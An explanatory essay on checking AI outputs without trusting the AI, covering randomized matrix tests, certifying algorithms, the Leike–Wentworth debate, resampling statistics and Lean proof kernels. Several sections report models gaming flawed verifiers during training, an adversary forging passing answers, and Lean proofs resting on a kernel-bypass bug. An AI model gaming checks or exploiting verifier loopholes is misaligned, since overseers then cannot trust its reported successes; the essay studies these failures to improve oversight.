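# How far AI outputs can be checked without trusting the AI: proofs, tests, experiments, predictions and judgement

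## What it means to check an output without trusting its producer

To verify a piece of work is to decide whether it is right by examining the work itself, as auditors and building inspectors do, whatever one thinks of the person or machine that produced it. This kind of checking has become urgent for AI because AI systems produce programs, proofs, designs and forecasts that read well whether or not they are right, and produce more of them than experts could redo by hand. No one can yet establish that a given answer is sound by examining the system's inner workings, so checkers need a procedure for accepting or rejecting the answer itself.

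When a locksmith cuts a spare key for a homeowner, the locksmith is the *producer*, the key is the output, and the *claim* is that the key opens the front door. A *check* is any procedure that takes an output and a claim about it and either accepts or rejects the output. Here, the check is to put the key in the lock and turn it. The owner doesn't need to trust the locksmith or the cutting machine, but must be at the right door, and the door must have been locked before the key went in. The *trust base* of a check is everything that must be right for an accepted output to be correct. If someone had left the door on the latch, a badly cut key might seem to open it. This would be a *false acceptance*, a wrong output that passes the check.

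Trying a key in the lock shows whether it opens the door. However often you repeat the test, it can't show that no other key opens the door, and the locksmith may have kept a copy.

How far a check can be relied on depends on how the producer's errors arise. Some producers err at random, like a tired clerk. Others have been through training, or have made many attempts of which somebody kept only the ones that passed. This *selection pressure* favours outputs that pass, whether or not they are right, so the errors that survive tend to be ones the check can't detect, even if nobody intended that. The hardest case is a producer that tries to get wrong outputs past the check. A check that catches nearly all random errors may catch none of these.

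### Freivalds's test

For a few checks, we can calculate the rate of false acceptance exactly, or at least prove an upper bound on it. A good example is the test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices A and B, pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Each of the n² entries in the product takes n multiplications, so the whole product takes n³, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose an untrusted program returns a matrix C as the product AB. Redoing the multiplication would show whether C is correct, but then there would have been little point in using the program.

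Freivalds's test goes like this:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the n columns and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call this list, or vector, r.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list of n numbers, and then multiply A by that list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two resulting lists agree in every place, and otherwise reject.

The test saves work in step 2 by computing A(Br), which equals (AB)r but doesn't require the full product AB. Each round multiplies a table by a list three times. Each of these takes at most n² ordinary multiplications, so a round takes about 3 million in the 1,000 by 1,000 case. Faster ways of computing the full product exist, and Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, gives the record as roughly n to the power 2.373. These methods are very involved and have large constant factors, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh.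 The test is still faster than these methods when n is large.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a table C with 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check rejects C. It also rejects C when r = (1, 1), because the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). When r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the faulty column is multiplied by zero and C passes, so the check catches the error in two of the four equally likely outcomes.

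The University of Washington's *lecture 13* gives a compact proof that the check catches any wrong C with probability at least one half. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The check accepts a wrong C only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one from row i. Once every coin except the one for column j has landed, the others fix a partial sum s for row i. If the last coin gives 0, the row's total is s, and if it gives 1, the total is s + d. These totals differ, so at most one of them is zero, and at least one of the last coin's two equally likely outcomes exposes the error, whatever the other coins did.

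A correct table always passes. A wrong one survives 20 rounds with fresh coins with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is one in 1,048,576. Those 20 rounds cost about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the direct product. (For tables with fewer than 60 rows the schoolbook method is actually cheaper.)

The proof does not depend on where C came from. The bound is the same for a program with a bug, a program that training has shaped to pass the check, and a cheat with unlimited computing power. It requires only that the producer commit to C before the coins are flipped. The bound covers a single submission, so a producer who can resubmit wrong tables without limit will eventually get one accepted.

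If the producer knows r in advance, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose r begins with a 1. The producer can compute the list A(Br), write it into the first column of C, and fill the other 999 columns with zeros. Then Cr equals A(Br), and the table passes even though it is almost all zeros. A producer who knows all 20 vectors can pass all 20 rounds with a table in which at least 980 columns are zero. Wrong tables can also pass without fraud. If the user draws 20 vectors once and reuses them through months of training, the training rewards any table that agrees with AB on those vectors, including infinitely many wrong ones.

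The user therefore has to trust that the coin flips stay secret, along with a few lines of code, the machine that runs them, and the assumption that A and B are the tables the user meant. The Edinburgh slides state the test for whole numbers and fractions. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so a user who relies on it has to accept lists that nearly agree, and errors small enough to fall within the tolerance can go undetected. A variant that needs less randomness does its arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n² and builds the whole vector from the powers of a single random number. Slides from Georgetown University present it as a defence against an "untrusted prover". If the random number stays hidden until C has been handed over, a wrong table passes one round with probability at most 1/n, or one in a thousand for the example above.

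### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) turned this style of test into a general method for checking each answer as a program produces it. Until then, software engineers had mostly tried to prove a program correct for every input or tested it on a sample of inputs.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate his definition. A checker receives a program, an input and a confidence number k. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the program is wrong on this input, the checker must output "buggy" with at least that probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on some other, either verdict is allowed. The checker must also run much faster than any program that solves the problem, since otherwise it could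 just run a second, correct program and compare the answers.

One example is modular exponentiation, the main operation in RSA encryption, which raises a number a to a huge power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. The checker first tests that the untrusted program is right for most exponents. To check the program's answer for b, it then picks a random f, runs the program on f and on b + f, and uses the rule that aᵇ times aᶠ equals aᵇ⁺ᶠ. The answers for b and f, multiplied together, should leave the same remainder as the answer for b + f. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with log log b, while the computation itself needs about log b. For an exponent of 2,048 binary digits, these are 11 and 2,048, though constant factors narrow the gap.

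The definition treats the program as a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input. An AI system that remembers earlier questions, or behaves differently when it detects a test, does not fit this definition, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism takes a more reliable approach. It checks an untrusted program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. According to the encyclopedia article *Graph isomorphism problem*, the checker tests a "yes" answer by marking a node in each network and running the program on the marked pair. It continues until it has either built a full node-by-node matching, which anybody can inspect, or found a contradiction in the program's answers.

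A producer can be required to supply evidence that its output is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns, with each output, a *witness*, which is an easily checked proof that this particular output is right. The paper's first example amounts to a seating problem, in which a wedding host wants to know whether two tables are enough to separate every pair of guests who have quarrelled. A conventional program answers only yes or no. A certifying program adds a seating plan to a "yes", and to a "no" it adds a ring of guests, odd in number, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can check the ring without knowing the theorem that every impossible case contains one.

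McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 such algorithms and argued that only these are satisfactory for complex tasks. They add that the checker must be simple and that the user must be able to see why the witness proves the answer. A rejection tells the user less than an acceptance, because the answer may be correct and only the witness faulty. The user has to trust only the checker, and Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes work that reduces even that trust by proving checkers correct in a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, the small program that checks each proof, is a checker in the same sense. The approach is still in use, and Beyer's *Certifying Software Verification* (2025) applies it to tools that analyse other programs.

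### Five kinds of check

Most of what people want from AI systems comes with no such witness. The checks available fall roughly into five kinds.

| Kind of check | What decides | Main cost | Delay | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A small program that examines every step | Writing the claim and the proof in a formal language | Usually seconds to hours | Anyone with the files and the checker |
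| Tests | The results of running a program on chosen inputs | Writing the inputs and expected results | Seconds to hours | Anyone with the code and the tests |
| Experiment | A measurement | Materials, instruments, skilled labour | Days to years | A laboratory with similar equipment and skill |
| Prediction | A later event, and a ruling on what happened | Framing a clear question, then waiting | Until the event | Nobody can rerun the event; others can re-read the record |
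| Judgement | The opinion of people or of another AI model | Experts' time, or computing | Seconds for a model, hours to months for people | Another judge, who may disagree |

The ranking of the five methods in the table changes depending on whether they are ordered by certainty, speed or the range of claims they can check, so proof comes first in some columns but not in others. A formal proof gives far more certainty than a panel of doctors, but no proof can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure in people, which takes a trial. A forecast about next year's election takes almost no effort to check and leaves its producer little room to influence the result, yet it is useless to someone who has to decide this week. Expert judgement is easy to mislead, but it is the only one of the five that can assess whether an essay is good. Freivalds's test belongs in more than one row, since it runs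 like a test and has an error rate that comes from a proof.

### Checkable enough to train on

Much recent interest in checking comes from the training of AI systems, which often works by letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as sort them into right and wrong.

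The theoretical paper *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that, even in very simple settings, an intractable writing task can become tractable with a verifier that can decide whether a half-finished text still has an acceptable ending. The word "verifiable" needs some caution, though. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models are good at.

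Wei's conditions concern training, but a person relying on an answer needs something else. Doctors reasonably rely on clinical trials, even though a trial fails the conditions on speed, scale and ranking because it takes years, tests one drug at a time and often ends in a plain yes or no. Now suppose a test suite wrongly accepts one faulty program in twenty. Over a million attempts, it still steers training towards better programs overall. But a hospital about to install one of those programs in its infusion pumps needs to know whether that particular program works. The one-in-twenty rate may also no longer hold, because training has since favoured whatever passes the tests.

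The condition on noise comes closest to covering both needs, but a close correlation is an average over the outputs somebody has already looked at. In one of Wei's own examples, any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, although engineers took years to build it. But the layperson can see that the pages load without being able to see whether the site stores passwords safely.

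Sometimes a single check serves both purposes. Wei cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. He also cites a problem of the type it works on, which is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Simple geometry is enough to check that a proposed arrangement fits, calculate its size and confirm a new record. But the score is not evidence that no smaller arrangement exists.

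### Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking were always easier than producing, people could give hard work to AI systems they do not trust and check the results themselves. For some problems, checking is far easier. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Loosely speaking, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it.

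Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, describes a plan to have AI systems do research on AI safety while people evaluate the results. The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which Leike calls a very general principle. He supports it with examples from NP, sport (spectators can tell who is winning), consumer goods, employment and, in most detail, academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement between reviewers shows only that they share a standard, which may not catch errors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike limited his claim that evaluation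 is easier to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

Wei agrees but lists more exceptions. Checking a Sudoku solution is trivial, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. He adds that preparing an answer key, or a set of test cases with ample coverage, can make a slow check fast.

John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so citing it shows only that checking is easy for problems selected on that basis. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The writer can stick to programs they understand, while the verifier has to handle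 every possible program, including one chosen to fool them.

Several replies under the post advise rejecting any program that doesn't obviously halt, and demanding either one that does or a proof along with the program. This is the same idea as a certifying algorithm, and it seems right as an answer to the example. It also works for one commenter's alternative example. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors and very hard to recognise one, but the difficulty disappears if the producer has to hand over the factors.

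Wentworth replies that an adversary will look for outputs the verifier wrongly believes to be obvious, which the verifier will never send back. His critics answer that although finding a security flaw in a large program is hard, confirming it is fairly easy once somebody points it out, so a second AI system could point out the flaws. Another commenter notes that confirming that no flaws remain is still hard, so the user never knows when the cycle of finding and fixing them is finished.

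The two camps are mostly talking about different kinds of claims. Leike's examples tend to claim that something does a job, which can be checked by looking at it. Wentworth's claim that something contains no flaws, which is easy to check only if the producer can supply a proof that covers all cases. Leike conceded much of this, writing that adversarial inputs may be far harder to evaluate and that a malicious system could plant a flaw in training code by manipulating only the source of randomness. His optimism is best supported for producers whose errors aren't designed to get past the reviewer. Part of the dispute may also be resolved by considering the parts of alignment research separately. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some are easier to evaluate than others.

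In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth uses household goods to dispute the view, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that verifying solutions is generally easy. He argues that if he researched any object in his house deeply, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. One reply was that shoppers have little time and still do much better by buying things than by making them. Wentworth's fridge example is harder to answer. He wants the fridge that best serves his long-term values, and he couldn't check even a mathematical proof that he had found it, because he can't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values are true. A commenter objected that this isn't a hard computational problem, since nobody can write it down as one. That is fair, but the shopper still can't check his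 choice. The same problem arises with software, where Wentworth estimates that formally stating what he wants from a contractor's code would take at least as much work as writing the code.

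## How much a passed check should raise confidence

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 of them right. A check passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It passes 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of the answers that pass are right. Someone who was 30% confident in an answer beforehand should be about 89% confident once it has passed.

In general, let p be the share of outputs that are correct, s the rate at which correct outputs pass and f the rate at which wrong ones pass. Then

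P(correct, given a pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator counts outputs that are correct and pass, and the denominator adds the false acceptances. This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to use with odds, because a pass multiplies the odds by s/f. Here s/f is 19, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 57 to 7. If the questions are so hard that only 1% of the answers are right, a pass raises confidence only to 16%, so most accepted answers are wrong even though the check stops 95% of wrong answers.

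Confidence depends more on f than on s. In the example, where confidence is 89%, halving f raises it to 94%, while cutting s from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers it only to 81%. But a check with a low s throws away correct work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an AI system that repairs software bugs. With one attempt per bug, it fixed 32.5% of them. When a model judge had to approve each repair, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the system had no second attempt.

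### Trying again until something passes

The obvious remedy is to allow more attempts. On a single problem, where p, s and f stay the same from one attempt to the next, this makes a pass more likely but doesn't make the passing answer any more trustworthy. Let A = ps + (1 − p)f be the chance that one attempt passes. If the user makes N independent attempts and picks at random among those that pass, Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

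(ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ)

In the example, A is 0.32. The chance of success is 28.5% with one attempt and 87% with ten, and more attempts cannot raise it above 89%.

If the system cannot solve a problem, p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is zero, and so is the ceiling. More attempts only raise the chance of a false acceptance. If the check accepts a wrong answer with probability f = 0.01, a hundred independent attempts produce at least one false acceptance with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and five hundred make it almost certain. A user who sees only the attempt that passed cannot tell how many were made.

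Real workloads mix solvable and unsolvable problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, has an average solve rate of 27% on Iyengar's sample of 128 mathematics questions. If the questions were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer on 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the questions. The number of rejections before a pass is therefore evidence of how hard the problem is. An early pass probably comes from an easy problem and a late one from a hard problem, where correct answers are rare.

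*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses a simple model in which programming tasks are either easy or hard. It estimates that 58% of tasks were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and that the tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these estimates, a program that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 58% for a program that passes after one rejection, and to 42% after two. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, even a second attempt isn't worth making.

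Stroebl and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and much larger extended test suites as a proxy for correctness. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. For many weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than the first attempts of the stronger GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts could not match its accuracy. With the same four-to-one cost, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even when computing was free. The decline was much more gradual for some model families than others, and they could not explain why.

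In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since checked this effect by hand. They had a model answer mathematics problems up to eight times each and compared its final answers with an answer key. Three mathematics PhDs then read 300 of the passing answers without knowing how many attempts each had needed. They rejected 28% of the answers that had needed two attempts, 35% of those that had needed three or four, and 49% of those that had needed five to eight. The key covered only final answers, so a rejection largely means that the reasoning behind a matching answer was unsound. This matters less to someone who only wants the number than to someone who wants a derivation to learn from or to train on.

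### Three producers

The value of f depends on which model's errors the check has to catch, as well as on the check itself. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests for 17 models. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among weaker models, but they measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, so both findings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that every correct program passes, and that Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Then 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's. An error rate measured on one model's output shouldn't be applied to another's.

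The formula applies differently to each of the three kinds of producer. For a *careless producer*, whose mistakes are unrelated to what the check can detect, a value of f measured on a sample can go into the formula. For a *selected producer*, shaped by training or filtering that favoured outputs that passed, f tends to rise as the selection continues. An *adversarial producer* tries to get wrong outputs past the check.

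Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a language model's answers. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model to define the true score and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected for answers that a small reward model scored highly, either through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts, or by taking the best-scoring of n answers. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

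For the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true score follows d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000, although d increases only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). More training data for the small reward model improved the true score, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they did not find an explicit law for this.

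That study judged truth only by another model's opinion, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can compute the right answer. A model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the program could work out exactly which features of the request decided the outcome. One flawed check rewarded explanations that named enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps the model was padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The check's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

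The harm from this check appeared in all ten replication runs, though its size varied and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. A second check overlooked padding in a different way, and the model exploited it even more heavily. A third, which looked only at whether the decision was right, did less damage. It soon passed everything, which left the model with nothing to learn from. A language-model judge did no measurable harm.

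*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a starker case. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on automatic checks. A small language model had to rewrite strings of digits according to rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each question also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Before RLVR, the model had learned from equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that pass. After RLVR, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The hints and earlier training made the loophole very easy to find, so we can't infer much about how often training finds one unaided. But the experiment shows that once training has found a loophole, a pass can be very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

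Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem. The check can give the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are wrong. Training then proceeds identically in both and leaves the same record of questions, answers and rewards, so no monitor working from that record alone can tell the two worlds apart. A monitor with information about the task can do better, but the check didn't supply that information. In the digit experiment, using the true verdicts on a random quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training brought correctness to 95.2%. Auditing every accepted answer brought it to 97.2%.

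Training can tolerate a lot of error in a check if the errors are random. If correct answers earn an average reward of s and wrong ones an average of f, training still favours correct answers as long as s is larger than f, though learning is slower. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a check's errors as random and derive corrections from the two error rates. In essence, subtracting f from each reward and dividing by s − f restores an average of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

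This no longer works when the model can influence which errors occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and concludes that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate. In one study it cites, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from about 76% to 72%, although another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a second study, by Egashira and colleagues, the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. Such an error may be very rare when training begins, so a low f measured beforehand is weak evidence that the check will remain reliable when a model is trained on it.

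An adversarial producer needs only one wrong output that passes the check, so it hardly matters how common such outputs are. The check protects against this producer only if no such output exists or the producer can't find one. In Freivalds's test, wrong tables that would pass do exist, but the producer can't tell which they are unless the coin flips leak. A proof checker without bugs offers a stronger kind of protection, because no proof of a false statement can pass it.

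If the adversary can find a passing wrong output whenever it wants one, f is effectively 1. In the opening example, a pass would then lower confidence from 30% to 29%, because correct outputs sometimes fail. Software tests can be vulnerable to this. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that was tried on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For 28.5% of those tasks, it found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Such repairs may also exist for the remaining tasks, where it found none.

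### What a second check adds

Two checks that each pass 5% of wrong outputs would together pass only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent. Usually they aren't. For a given wrong output, score each check 1 if it passes the output and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has mean f and variance f(1 − f). The chance that both checks pass the output is the average of the two scores' product, which equals the product of their means plus their covariance. If r is the correlation between the checks' mistakes, this gives

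P(both pass a wrong output) = f² + rf(1 − f)

The table uses f = 0.05. The last column uses the opening example's values, p = 0.3 and s = 0.95, and assumes the checks' verdicts on correct outputs have the same correlation.

| Correlation r | Wrong outputs that pass both checks | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 89.1% |

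Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks nearly triples the rate of false acceptance. Correlation arises whenever some wrong outputs are more convincing than others, or when the same misunderstanding went into both checks. It can be large between AI judges. In one of Iyengar's mathematics datasets, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Adding judges to a majority vote then helps little, and it can do harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Voting over repeated attempts by one model has a similar limit. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), any number of attempts with correlation ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten if ρ is 0.1.

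A weaker check of a different kind can be a better addition than a stricter one that resembles the first. If the first check passes 5% of wrong outputs, adding one that passes 20% but makes unrelated mistakes reduces the share that pass both to 1%. Adding one that also passes 5%, but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, reduces it only to 2.6%.

These figures hold for a careless producer. Training a system on both checks effectively turns them into a single check, because training favours any output that passes both, right or wrong. A check kept out of training avoids that direct pressure. An adversarial producer needs only one wrong output that passes both checks, and a low correlation measured on ordinary mistakes doesn't rule out such an output.

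## Proofs checked by a small trusted program

The best check against a producer that tries to cheat is one that no wrong output can pass. Proof assistants come closest to this, because they accept a mathematical proof only after a small program, the *kernel*, has confirmed every step. Much of the recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. The current version, Lean 4, was officially released in 2023 (Broekhoff, 2025). A non-profit called the Lean FRO now develops Lean.

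### From source text to accepted theorem

A small example, adapted from the slides *Lean* on de Moura's website, takes two lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_three : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if some k satisfies n = 2k + 1. The second states that 3 is odd and gives a proof, which consists of the value k = 1 and an instruction to check by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

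These lines never reach the kernel. A much larger program, the *elaborator*, first fills in everything the author left out. It works out that the angle brackets must hold a number and a proof about that number, so the claim that remains is 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. It then runs `decide`, which is a *tactic*, a program that writes part of a proof. The result is a *proof term*, a complete proof in Lean's basic language. With some details left out, it reads:

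```
Exists.intro 1 (of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true))
```

In Lean, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is the type of a variable in a program, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement:

1. It replaces `odd 3` with its definition, so the term has to prove that some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1.
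2. `Exists.intro` is the rule that proves existence from an example. The example is 1, so the rest of the term has to prove 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
3. `of_decide_eq_true` proves an equation if a standard procedure for testing it returns "true". The kernel runs the procedure on this equation and gets "true".
4. `Eq.refl true` proves that "true" equals itself, which is what step 3 needs. The types match, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

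If the author had offered 2 instead of 1, the procedure would have returned "false", because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The tactic would normally detect this first, but if a faulty tactic built the term anyway, the kernel would reject it, since `Eq.refl true` doesn't prove that "false" equals "true".

The last step is to check what the proof assumed. The command `#print axioms odd_three` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, and here the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection.

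### Why the producer's honesty drops out

This division of labour follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project for checking proofs by computer in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces proofs simple enough for a small, independent program to check. That program should reject any proof containing a mistake made by the elaborator, the tactics or the AI system that wrote the source text, however large and unreliable they are.

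*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves a general version of this. It models an AI prover as a loop in which a proposer offers candidates and a fixed procedure checks each one. The verdict depends only on the candidate and the statement, so a "yes" is correct whatever the proposer is. A "no" is much weaker, because if no algorithm can decide the whole class of problems, any such loop with a limit on its attempts fails on infinitely many problems that have an answer. A better model solves more problems within that limit, but its accepted proofs are no more certain than a worse model's.

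So a correct kernel has a false acceptance rate of zero, whether the producer is careless, selected or adversarial, and retrying until a proof passes does no harm. Nothing has to be kept secret from the producer, including the kernel's source code, whereas the coin flips in Freivalds's test must stay secret.

However, a lot of correct work fails this check. A model may find a valid argument but be unable to write it in Lean, often because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks a standard result the argument relies on. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that scores on their benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. A conjecture may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no submission can succeed.

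The Equational Theories Project, a large online collaboration in algebra, shows how much human review this kind of check can save. Its members wanted to know which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review contributions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that this would not have worked for millions of statements. Participants instead put their proofs, some written by hand and others produced with automated provers, in a shared repository where Lean checked them, so nobody had to judge whether a contributor was competent. It also helped that if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third without a separate proof. Only 10,657 of about 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. The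 hardest single result took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project reached its main goal in April 2025.

With a general checker, people also don't need to write a separate one for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with two others that pose open problems in mathematics. One uses a separate verifier for each problem, and its organisers removed two problems in July 2026 because the verifiers might not have recognised correct solutions. The other accepts a proposed formula if it agrees with a known value to many decimal places, so it needs an AI judge to reject answers that simply contain the digits. A formula that passes both checks could still be wrong, because numerical agreement doesn't prove it.

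### What enlarges the trust base

The kernel's check shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms used in its proof, which the reader may not accept. Anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, including the statement they're supposed to prove. The placeholder `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof, also introduces an axiom. A reader can find both by checking the list of axioms the proof depends on.

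In the example above, the kernel itself ran the procedure behind `decide`, but the kernel is slow at large calculations. A related tactic, `native_decide`, compiles the procedure into machine code, runs that, and records the answer as an axiom. The reader must then trust Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. Compiled code can also differ from the definition it stands for. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that such differences have led to proofs of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement can be proved.

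A third risk comes from relying on the producer's copy of Lean. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it, and that code can record a theorem without sending it through the kernel. The producer may also have altered its copy of Mathlib. Accepting a message from the producer's machine that the proof compiled without errors therefore requires trusting the producer.

An AI system can learn to exploit gaps of this kind during training without anybody looking for them. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug allowed the tactic `apply?` to report success although no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. One was for a problem in the benchmark miniF2F and two were for PutnamBench problems. They conclude that systems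 trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but training that rewards accepted proofs does favour errors of this kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise developers to use the strictest available verification during training as well as in the final test.

### Comparator and SafeVerify

Lean's designers built it mainly for people who want to know whether their own proofs are right. In a May 2025 post on Lean's chat forum, Rute (2025) called for a checker that people could reasonably use for AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, where the author may be trying to cheat. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any way to bypass this checker as seriously as a fault in the kernel.

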